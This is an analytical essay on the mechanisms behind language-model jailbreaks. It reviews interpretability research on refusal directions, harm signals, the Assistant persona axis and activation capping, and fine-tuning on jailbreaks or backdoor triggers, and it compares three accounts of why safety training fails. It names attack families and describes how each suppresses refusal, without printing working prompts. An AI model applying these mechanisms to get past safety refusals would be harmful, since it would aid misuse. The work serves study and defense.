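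If a jailbreak works through competing objectives, a stronger push towards answering could outweigh a refusal signal that stays strong, or the prompt could weaken the refusal signal. Only the first pattern would distinguish competing objectives from persona selection, which also predicts a weak refusal signal.

Under persona selection, the character who answers may know that the request is harmful and not care. Using distance from the Assistant as a sign of persona selection assumes that the jailbreak makes a different character answer. If it only makes the model expect a more compliant Assistant, the measured distance might hardly change.

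A weak harm signal doesn't prove mismatched generalization. The signal would also be weak if the Assistant accepted a false excuse, which would be a failure of judgement.

All of these signs are reliable only if a direction found with ordinary prompts has the same meaning in a jailbreak. Writing a harmful answer may itself change the activations, so it is best to measure them before the answer starts. A correlation isn't enough to show that a signal matters. If it does, changing it should change what the model does.

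### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. For each layer and token position they computed

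r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gave many candidate directions for each model. The researchers kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused refusal when added, while changing little else.

On Llama 3 8B, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a separate safety classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. The direction therefore has a causal role in refusal, but Arditi and colleagues warn that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

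Later work found more than one direction linked to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's limited abilities. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and co-authors that found families of directions that can control refusal. A low reading on one direction therefore doesn't show that every part of the refusal mechanism is inactive.

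The choice of prompts also affects what the direction measures. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. The second comparison measures refusal more directly, though most of the refused prompts are presumably harmful as well.

The result most relevant to persona selection may be that removing the direction changed little besides refusal. In preliminary tests on Llama 3 8B, replies to harmless prompts were almost indistinguishable with and without it. When asked which of several requests it would reject, the altered model still picked out the harmful ones, although its reasons made little sense. It still described itself as the Assistant would, but it no longer refused. This shows that a model can comply without becoming another character,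 though a jailbreak prompt may work differently from this intervention.

The change also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Some of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where the cautious answer can also be the accurate one, so the drop may come from the lost refusals. It could also mean that the direction represents a little more of the Assistant's character than its tendency to refuse.

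### What an optimized string does to refusal

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study an optimized jailbreak string on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the string added, and with a random string of the same length. The direction was strongly active for the plain instructions and stayed active with the random string. With the optimized string, its activity fell almost to the level for harmless instructions.

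They then examined the eight attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally took information from the harmful instruction, but when the optimized string was present, much of their attention shifted to the string.

This gives some support to the idea that such strings exploit a fault in the network. The random string was presumably just as unlike the safety training data, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the effect. The team also measured this at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any agreeable opening. But they studied one string on one small model, and chose that string from 100 because it worked on many requests.

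### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated what the refusal direction represents. They measured activations in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token before the reply.

The useful prompts were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations on the accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those on other harmful requests, and its activations on the refused harmless requests resembled those on other harmless ones. At the last formatting token, the activations instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. The earlier position seems to mainly encode whether a request is harmful, and the later one mainly whether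 the model will refuse it.

They turned the first of these into a score for each request:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Here h is the activation at the end of the instruction, and each μ is the average activation for one group of instructions. A positive score means the instruction looks more like the harmful group.

The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2, yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the best harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the best refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

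To tell the directions apart, the team asked each model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This shows that the directions do different things. It's weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm, because "No" is also a way to refuse. The refusal direction could have made the request seem more harmful while also pushing the model towards saying "No", and the second effect would have hidden the first.

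The team then looked at prompts that had jailbroken each model. The table shows the share of these prompts with a positive harm score, meaning the model still represented the request as harmful.

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Prewritten templates around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

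Optimized strings clearly lack the sign of mismatched generalization, because the models nearly always represented the request as harmful and refusal failed at some later point. The same is true of templates on the two Llama models. On Qwen2, though, nearly half of the successful templates made the model represent the request as harmless, so Zhao and colleagues' general conclusion that templates mainly suppress refusal fits Qwen2 less well than the Llama models.

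Persuasive rewording often lowered the harm score itself. This looks like the misjudgement that the role-play experiments suggested, in which a legitimate-sounding purpose makes the request seem acceptable. Alternatively, the rewording may have hidden the harm from almost any reader, or removed some of it. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful text, caught at most 17.8% of the same persuasive prompts but at least 97.8% of the optimized strings.

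Low refusal signals are less informative. Zhao and colleagues found them for most of the templates and optimized strings, but the position they measured tracks whether the model is about to refuse. A low signal there shows little more than that the jailbreak worked. We can't use it to determine whether another objective outweighed refusal, another persona took over or a fault disabled the refusal mechanism.

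The experiment also didn't include ciphers or rare languages, where mismatched generalization makes its main predictions, and it didn't measure the persona. It identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, so some of the jailbreaks it counted as successful may have produced useless answers.

A fine-tuning test gives further evidence that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed, so the training had mainly broken the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

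### One mechanism or several

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery argued in 2024 that effective jailbreaks reduce how harmful a prompt seems to the model. Their evidence included activations at the last token before the reply. Zhao and colleagues object that jailbreak activations at that token may resemble those of harmless prompts only because the model accepts both kinds of prompt.

The objection doesn't affect their other finding, that a direction taken from one class of jailbreak can weaken jailbreaks from quite different classes. If many jailbreaks cause the same loss of the refusal signal, restoring that signal should help against all of them, even if they cause the loss in different ways.

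Kirch and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found more differences between attack families. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes predicted success well for attack methods included in their training data, but often failed on other methods.

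These results are compatible if different jailbreaks affect the model differently at first but share a later step. A probe can rely on anything in the activations that correlates with success, including the style of a particular attack, while an added direction can act on the shared step. A probe's failure to transfer between two families of attacks therefore doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms, because the probe may have learned to recognize the wording of one family.

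A fairer test would train probes to detect only harm, using ordinary requests, and then measure the harm score for every family of jailbreaks before the model replies. If ciphers work because of mismatched generalization, successful ones should score low even on models that can decode them. Refusal suppression should leave the score high if it works through competing objectives.

### The Assistant Axis

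Testing persona selection requires a measure of who is speaking, and *The Assistant Axis* provides one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each model 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't take on the role, and the average activation over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role. They then computed

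axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

The axis captures the main way the roles differ. In all three models, it resembled the direction along which the role vectors varied most, and the default Assistant lay close to one end. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lay towards that end, while roles such as bard and ghost lay towards the other.

The researchers tested jailbreaks using 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question from the dataset by Shah and colleagues. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a persona. Steering the activations towards the Assistant reduced the rate of harmful answers considerably, while steering them away raised it slightly.

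The team also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant:

h ← h + max(τ − h · v, 0) × v

Here h is the activation, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the activation falls below τ on the axis, capping moves it back up to τ. Otherwise, capping leaves it unchanged. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role data, which was roughly the average position of the default Assistant's responses. They applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

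Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the value of τ using results from these same jailbreaks and tests, so the effect might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

This is the best causal evidence that moving away from the Assistant contributes to role-play jailbreaks. Capping seems to work more by changing the model's character than by simply making it refuse more, although the axis might also overlap with refusal. Models steered towards the Assistant usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some of them.

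If the original rate of harmful answers was between 65% and 88%, a 60% reduction still leaves it at about 26% to 35%, far higher than without a jailbreak. Either capping restores the Assistant persona only partly, or some of the compliance doesn't depend on the model leaving that persona.

Another experiment measured the persona before the harmful request, so writing a harmful answer couldn't have caused the movement. The model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then received the harmful question in the second turn. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

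Distance from the Assistant accounts for only roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. To predict compliance, we also need to know which character the model has moved towards. Models that stayed near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers in this test.

The model's position on the axis also depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. If evidence about the speaker accumulated steadily, as in the persona-weight formula, earlier messages would have a more lasting influence. The comparison is imperfect because what a user writes next depends on the conversation so far. But in the Qwen role-play mentioned earlier, ordinary questions moved the model back along the axis far enough that it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

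The main experiments used only persona-based jailbreaks, so they left out the most informative comparison, which is with encoded input. If a model stays near the Assistant's end of the axis while answering a harmful request in Base64, the change-of-speaker explanation fails for that request. If it moves away, that would support the suggestion that the Assistant is less well specified in code. The researchers would first need to check where harmless Base64 requests fall on the axis, since an unusual format might shift the measurement without any change of character.

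### A jailbreak traced step by step

Researchers at Anthropic traced one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The prompt hid a dangerous word in a spelling puzzle, then asked the model to solve the puzzle and explain how to make what the word named. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused after the first sentence.

The researchers built a simplified map of which internal features influenced which others. It showed that the model worked out the letters separately, without first assembling the whole word internally. The model therefore had no representation of the dangerous request while reading the prompt, and could identify the request only after writing the word.

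The model still didn't stop answering as soon as it recognised what it was being asked. Features that favour grammatical and coherent text led it to finish the sentence it had begun, and it could then refuse at the start of the next one.

The case combines late recognition with a conflict between objectives. The late recognition resembles mismatched generalization because the form of the request kept the safety mechanism from responding. But mismatched generalization concerns inputs that the model understands, and here the model hadn't yet identified the word, so the match is only partial. The delay afterwards is a fairly literal example of competing objectives, because text prediction held back a refusal that the model was already moving towards.

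Persona selection adds little here. Once a reply has started to give dangerous instructions, that should be strong evidence that the speaker is a persona that complies, so the refusal one sentence later is surprising on this account. A supporter could answer that the Assistant was speaking throughout and noticed the problem late, but then a change of persona doesn't explain the initial compliance.

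This sequence comes from one prompt on one model. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't tell how common the sequence is among jailbreaks.

### What post-training adds

In a pure selection account, post-training only changes how much weight the model gives to characters it learned in pretraining. Some internal evidence supports this. *The Assistant Axis* reports that steering pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis shifted the models' descriptions of their purpose towards helping professions such as therapist and consultant. Much of the Assistant therefore seems to come from human characters that the models had learned before post-training.

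Refusal has a more mixed origin, partly in pretraining and partly in post-training. Arditi and colleagues found that in four pretrained models, harmful prompts activated the refusal direction taken from the corresponding chat model, while harmless prompts didn't. They conclude that safety training reuses an existing representation. But pretrained models don't refuse harmful requests by default, so the chat models more likely inherited a way of telling harmful text from harmless text, which post-training would then have to connect to refusing.

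Post-training may have created some of this connection. Marks and colleagues describe features specific to post-trained models, which often relate to refusal or to a chat's formatting tokens. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that these tokens matter for refusal. When they left out the formatting tokens after the user's request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2.

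A supporter of persona selection can reply that these tokens mark the Assistant as the next speaker, so removing them makes other speakers more likely. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the new features extend the Assistant or come from separate learning. Both possibilities are consistent with their version of the account, in which post-training also refines the Assistant. New features of either kind would contradict a version in which post-training only selects an existing persona.

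### The evidence for each jailbreak family

Apart from the Claude case, these measurements come from open-weight models, many of them small and several years old. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between models with similar representations, so the signs below may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The rows on rare languages and gradual escalation draw on measurements in earlier sections.

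| Jailbreak family | Sign observed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model moves away from the Assistant, and limiting the movement reduces harmful answers | Fairly strong: causal tests on large open models, but many harmful answers remain |
| Optimized strings | The model registers harm, but the refusal signal falls before the reply starts | Moderate: harm scores from three models, but the attention result comes from one string on one small model |
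| Prewritten templates | The two Llama models register harm, but Qwen2 does so only about half the time | Moderate for the Llama models, unclear for Qwen2 |
| Persuasive rewording | The model often registers little harm | Moderate: three models, but the reworded requests may really be milder |
| Rare languages | The model registers harm too weakly to refuse, and hardly at all in the rarest languages | Moderate: adding a harm or refusal direction restores many refusals, but mostly in small models |
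| Spelling puzzle | The model recognizes the request late, then finishes its sentence before refusing | Weak: one prompt on one model |
| Gradual escalation | The harmful reply looks more like harmless text to the model | Weak: one attack, and no test of a change in persona |
| Base64 and ciphers | Not measured in these experiments | None |
| Long lists of examples | Not measured in these experiments | None |

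## Whether the accounts can be combined

A single equation can express most of both accounts. It follows from the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards good replies and subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived the model that would score best on this objective. Their formula covers whole texts. For a reply y to a prompt x, with the pretrained model as the reference, it becomes

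π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

- π*(y | x) is the probability that the best-scoring model gives the reply.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives it.
- r(x, y) is the reward for the reply.
- β is the weight of the penalty.
- Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all replies to x add up to 1.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. With the penalty, the model can still give any reply the pretrained model could, and training only makes the badly rewarded ones rarer. Without the penalty, the best-scoring model would give only the replies with the highest reward.

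### What training does to the personas

As in the persona-weight formula, the pretrained model's predictions can be written as a mixture of personas k:

π₀(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k)

Putting this into the first equation and collecting the terms for each persona gives its weight after training:

q(k | x) = p(k | x) × Aₖ(x) / Z(x)

Aₖ(x) = Σ_y p(y | x, k) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Aₖ(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that persona k would give, so training favours personas whose replies earn high rewards. It also changes the replies of each persona:

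q(y | x, k) = p(y | x, k) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Aₖ(x)

The first change is selection and the second is refinement, and Marks and colleagues include both in their model. The formula also supports the commenter's reply to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, because the ratio between two characters' weights stays the same if they earn the same rewards.

### Where each explanation enters

Suppose that every reply either complies or refuses, that replies of the same kind earn the same reward, and that the reward is the sum of a helpfulness part and a safety part. Then

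log-odds of complying = log(pretrained odds of complying) + h − s

Here h is how much the helpfulness part favours complying, and s, the safety gap, is how much the safety part favours refusing. Both are in units of r/β.

A persona prompt or a compliant opening raises the pretrained odds, because answers more often follow such text in pretraining documents. An instruction that a refusal would break can do this too, but it can also raise h, since developers reward models for following instructions. Missing coverage lowers s. In this illustration, the pretrained model complies nine times for every refusal:

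| Prompt | Pretrained odds | h | s | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2% |
| Complying speaker made likelier | 999 | 0 | 6 | 71% |
| Instruction that a refusal would break | 9 | 4.7 | 6 | 71% |
| Form that safety training missed | 9 | 0 | 1 | 77% |

Three different causes give nearly the same result, so someone who sees only the replies learns the total of the three terms but can't tell which one changed.

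The accounts overlap most in the second row. Persona selection attributes the higher pretrained odds to evidence about the speaker, and competing objectives attributes them to text prediction. Because both explanations concern π₀, they can predict the same compliance rates but differ on how the pretrained model arrives at its predictions, so behaviour alone often can't distinguish them.

The equation predicts that each example in a long list adds as much to the log-odds after safety training as before it, as long as the safety gap stays the same, because training subtracts s without changing the evidence in the prompt. This roughly matches Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training moved the starting point of their curves but not the slope. It fits less well with Wolf and colleagues' estimate that each bad sentence counts for about five times as much in a chat model as in its pretrained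 version, though that estimate relies on fine-tuned stand-ins for the bad component.

At the optimum, the reward also lowers the odds of a harmful reply whoever is speaking. Suppose a role-play prompt completely replaces the Assistant with a villain who complied 99% of the time in the pretrained model. Training lowers his odds of complying from 99 to about 0.25, so he complies 20% of the time. To comply 80% of the time after training, he would need pretrained odds of about 1,600 to 1. Role-play prompts that work this often may therefore also lower s, perhaps because safety training includes few replies in a villain's voice. In that case, role-play would work partly through mismatched generalization.

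*Blind Compliance* (2026) combines the accounts in another way, arguing that training on people's preferences itself makes models vulnerable to persona jailbreaks, especially those that control the model through a sustained relationship. In the equation, such a prompt would raise h along with the pretrained odds. But preference training doesn't always have this effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with two methods that learn from pairs of better and worse replies, then tested it against a well-known persona jailbreak. Of the six versions they compared, the one trained with direct preference optimization was among the most vulnerable, and the one trained with odds ratio preference optimization was the least. Both runs started from a model that had already been through post-training, so they don't show the effect of the original preference training.

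### Whether real models reach the optimum

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The reward may define the wrong target, or training may fail to reach the right one. Shallow safety alignment looks like the second kind. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the pretrained model continues the answer 999 times for every refusal. With a safety gap of 6, the best-scoring model would still refuse 29% of the time, provided a late refusal earns the full safety reward. Qi and colleagues instead found that a few tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model's predictions were close to the pretrained model's.

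Developers may not train towards this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained this way to be at the optimum. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward in real training runs rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model.

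If a model did reach the optimum, halving β would double the safety gap from 6 to 12 and cut the persona prompt's success from 71% to 0.6%. Korbak and colleagues also describe a stricter target that gives forbidden text a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged. A model that reached this target would never give a forbidden reply, whichever persona it adopted, so on the combined view, persona jailbreaks are possible only because the safety gap is finite.

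The penalty's effect on safety also depends on the reference model. A penalty for leaving the pretrained model works against refusal, as Wei and colleagues argued, but a penalty for leaving a safety-trained model should help preserve it. One of the six methods that Vennemeyer and colleagues compared adds a similar penalty, presumably measured from the model before their fine-tuning. They say it limited the growth of vulnerability, but their averages across training lengths don't clearly support this. On mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

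### What reward means for an unfamiliar prompt

The explanation of mismatched generalization as a smaller s has a problem. A reward model can score a reply to a request in Zulu, but if training never includes one, that score has no direct effect on the chat model. The r in the equation therefore has to mean what the network learned, and this can be defined from the two models:

learned r(x, y) = β × log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

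With this definition, the equation holds for any trained model π, whether or not it reached an optimum, so no jailbreak could contradict it. If a cipher works, for example, the learned safety gap for ciphers must have been small, or the pretrained odds must have been high.

The equation is still useful for measuring jailbreaks. Researchers could give the same prompts to a safety-trained model and its pretrained version and compare the log-odds of complying. A prompt that raises the safety-trained model's compliance from 2% to 71% adds 4.8 to its log-odds. If the prompt also adds 4.8 to the pretrained model's log-odds, the whole effect comes from the prior. If it adds nothing there, the prompt has changed what safety training contributes, through h or s.

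Separating h from s would take another comparison, such as adding the same instruction to harmless requests and measuring how strongly the trained model follows it. The result would be approximate, since a pretrained model may neither comply with a chat prompt nor refuse it. The method would also require a pretrained version, which companies seldom release for their strongest models.

### Many ways to divide a model into personas

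The same model can be described as a mixture of personas in more than one way. Nardo compared this difficulty to the preferred-basis problem in quantum mechanics, where the same physical state can be written as a sum of other states in many ways and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

The plain request from the earlier example shows what this means for jailbreaks. The pretrained model complies 90% of the time, and the safety gap is 6. Here are three ways to divide it into personas:

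| Personas in the pretrained model | Weight of the more compliant persona, before and after | Its compliance after training | Overall compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always complies, one always refuses | 90%, 2% | 100% | 2.2% |
| One complies 99% of the time, one 10% | 90%, 11% | 20% | 2.2% |
| A single persona complies 90% of the time | 100%, 100% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Training works entirely by persona selection in the first row and entirely by changing how one character behaves in the last. The replies are the same in every row, so the overall compliance rate can't show which description is right.

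Marks and colleagues give an example with the same ambiguity. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character lies. A jailbreak that gets the results out of the model might work by making Alice honest or by keeping Bob from appearing, and the answer would look the same either way.

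Wolf and colleagues offer a division whose components can be the sources of the training data, which lie outside the model. Each source has its own style and behaviour, and they group the sources into a well-behaved set and a badly behaved one. This is always mathematically possible, but a source such as a web forum contains many speakers, so the components needn't be characters.

### Training on jailbreaks

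*Jailbreak-Tuning* provides a test of the combination, because its experiments changed both the prompt and the training. The team fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with two small open-weight models, on data that contained a few harmful questions with compliant answers. In one condition, the harmful questions appeared alone. In the others, the team added the same kind of text to every harmful question in training and again when testing the model:

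- Competing-objectives jailbreaks, which included refusal suppression and a compliant opening.
- Mismatched-generalization jailbreaks, which used ciphers and low-resource languages.
- Harmless style instructions, which weren't jailbreaks on their own.
- Backdoors, meaning irrelevant text such as a fixed list of random words.

The training-failure account suggests different results for competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Training on competing-objectives jailbreaks should teach the model to resolve the conflict by answering, with no loss of quality. Training on ciphers should also remove refusals, but the answers should only be as good as the model's ability to use the cipher. Style instructions and random words don't create a conflict or hide the request, so they should add little to the effect of the harmful examples.

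Persona selection instead predicts that a model trained on harmful answers to jailbreak prompts will comply when the jailbreak is present and otherwise behave much as before. When the training prompt invites the harmful answer, as when a user requests insecure code, the answer is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character.

Competing-objectives jailbreaks had the highest average score on every model in the main comparison, close to the maximum of the StrongREJECT scale. The lead was statistically clear for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but not for every model. The more detailed figures below come from a smaller set of tests on GPT-4, with fewer harmful examples, and are averages over three stages of training. The last column is the score divided by the share of requests the model didn't refuse.

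| Text added to the harmful examples | Refusals | Score | Score per request not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Irrelevant statement (backdoor) | 69% | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Cipher | 47% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Competing-objectives jailbreak | 47% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Harmless style instruction | 32% | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The cipher and the competing-objectives jailbreak removed refusals equally well, but the cipher answers were much worse. This is what mismatched generalization predicts.

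Asking in English for an answer in a low-resource language generally weakened safety more than translating the whole request into that language, although this varied by model and language. This result is harder to explain because safety training should cover an English request better than a translated one. The paper suggests that the training may rarely have covered requests that end with an instruction about the output language. That is possible, but such an instruction could also have worked through competing objectives.

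The harmless style instruction did at least as well as the competing-objectives jailbreak, which counts against the idea that the conflict itself is essential. The instruction is a fairly good control because its wording closely follows the jailbreak's, but it describes ordinary users and asks the model to behave as usual.

It is also a problem for the simplest version of the combined equation, in which the prompt and the fine-tuning each add a separate amount to the log-odds. In that version, a prompt that doesn't jailbreak the original model should leave a fine-tuned model about as likely to refuse as the harmful examples alone would. Instead, the odds of not refusing were about 20 times as high with the style instruction as with the harmful examples alone. Fine-tuning must have linked compliance to that wording. The equation can account for this if the learned reward depends on the wording,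 but nobody could have used it to predict the size of the effect.

The prediction from persona selection was more accurate. After GPT-4 models were trained on the competing-objectives jailbreak, they answered harmful questions asked without it much as they had before. However, a model that had only learned to comply when a prompt contained certain words would behave the same way, and the paper compares the jailbreak to a backdoor.

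The random words could help distinguish persona selection from a simple learned trigger. They give the Assistant no reason to answer harmfully, so a character who complies after seeing them still looks like a bad character. If persona selection is right, a model trained with random words should therefore also become more harmful when the words are absent, whereas a model that had only learned a trigger should behave mostly as before without them. The team reported this comparison only for the competing-objectives jailbreak.

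Jailbreaks that worked better on the original models also tended to work better after training. This fits the combined equation, because fine-tuning starts from higher odds of complying when the prompt already raises them. But few of the jailbreaks worked well as prompts alone, so the correlation rests on a few informative cases. The team says it can't fully explain why adding a jailbreak, or sometimes an unrelated phrase, has such a large effect.

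### Whether characters are the right units

The combined account leaves open whether the components of π₀ are characters. They could also be kinds of document, or habits that apply in particular contexts, and the equation would be the same.

Explaining jailbreaks in terms of characters is useful only if a character links behaviours that could otherwise vary separately. If a prompt gives more weight to a reckless chemist persona, the model's tone, honesty and attitude to risk should all change along with its refusals. The evidence is mixed. Activation capping, which kept models near the Assistant persona, reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts. But Arditi and colleagues removed refusal while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

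The fine-tuning experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave mixed results. The result for inoculation prompting counted against a close link between character and vulnerability to jailbreaks, but the results for two other methods fit one. With direct preference optimization, agreement with dark personality statements and vulnerability both rose. Odds ratio preference optimization did not significantly change the personality answers, and it kept vulnerability low.

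It is also unclear how much of post-training consists of choosing among things the model already knows. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning, meaning that each training example only raises or lowers the weight of existing hypotheses about who is writing. They consider this view somewhat too strong, partly because trained models have new internal features related to refusal. The other evidence they cite is mixed. Models in one study struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but small models in another seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

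The equation describes the probabilities of replies but not the mechanism that produces them, so it isn't enough to answer this question. A refusal circuit built entirely in post-training could give the same probabilities as a change in persona weights.

A fair test would compare a prediction based on the persona account with a simpler one. Researchers would describe a fixed set of characters to a pretrained model and record how each one answers harmless questions and harmful requests. They would then give the safety-trained model a jailbreak, ask it only the harmless questions, and use its answers to estimate how much weight each character had gained. From those weights, they would predict how often the model complies with harmful requests. The simpler prediction would use only the pretrained model's odds of complying under the same jailbreak and a single safety gap estimated from plain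 requests. If the character-based prediction were no more accurate, there would be little reason to describe the prior in terms of characters.
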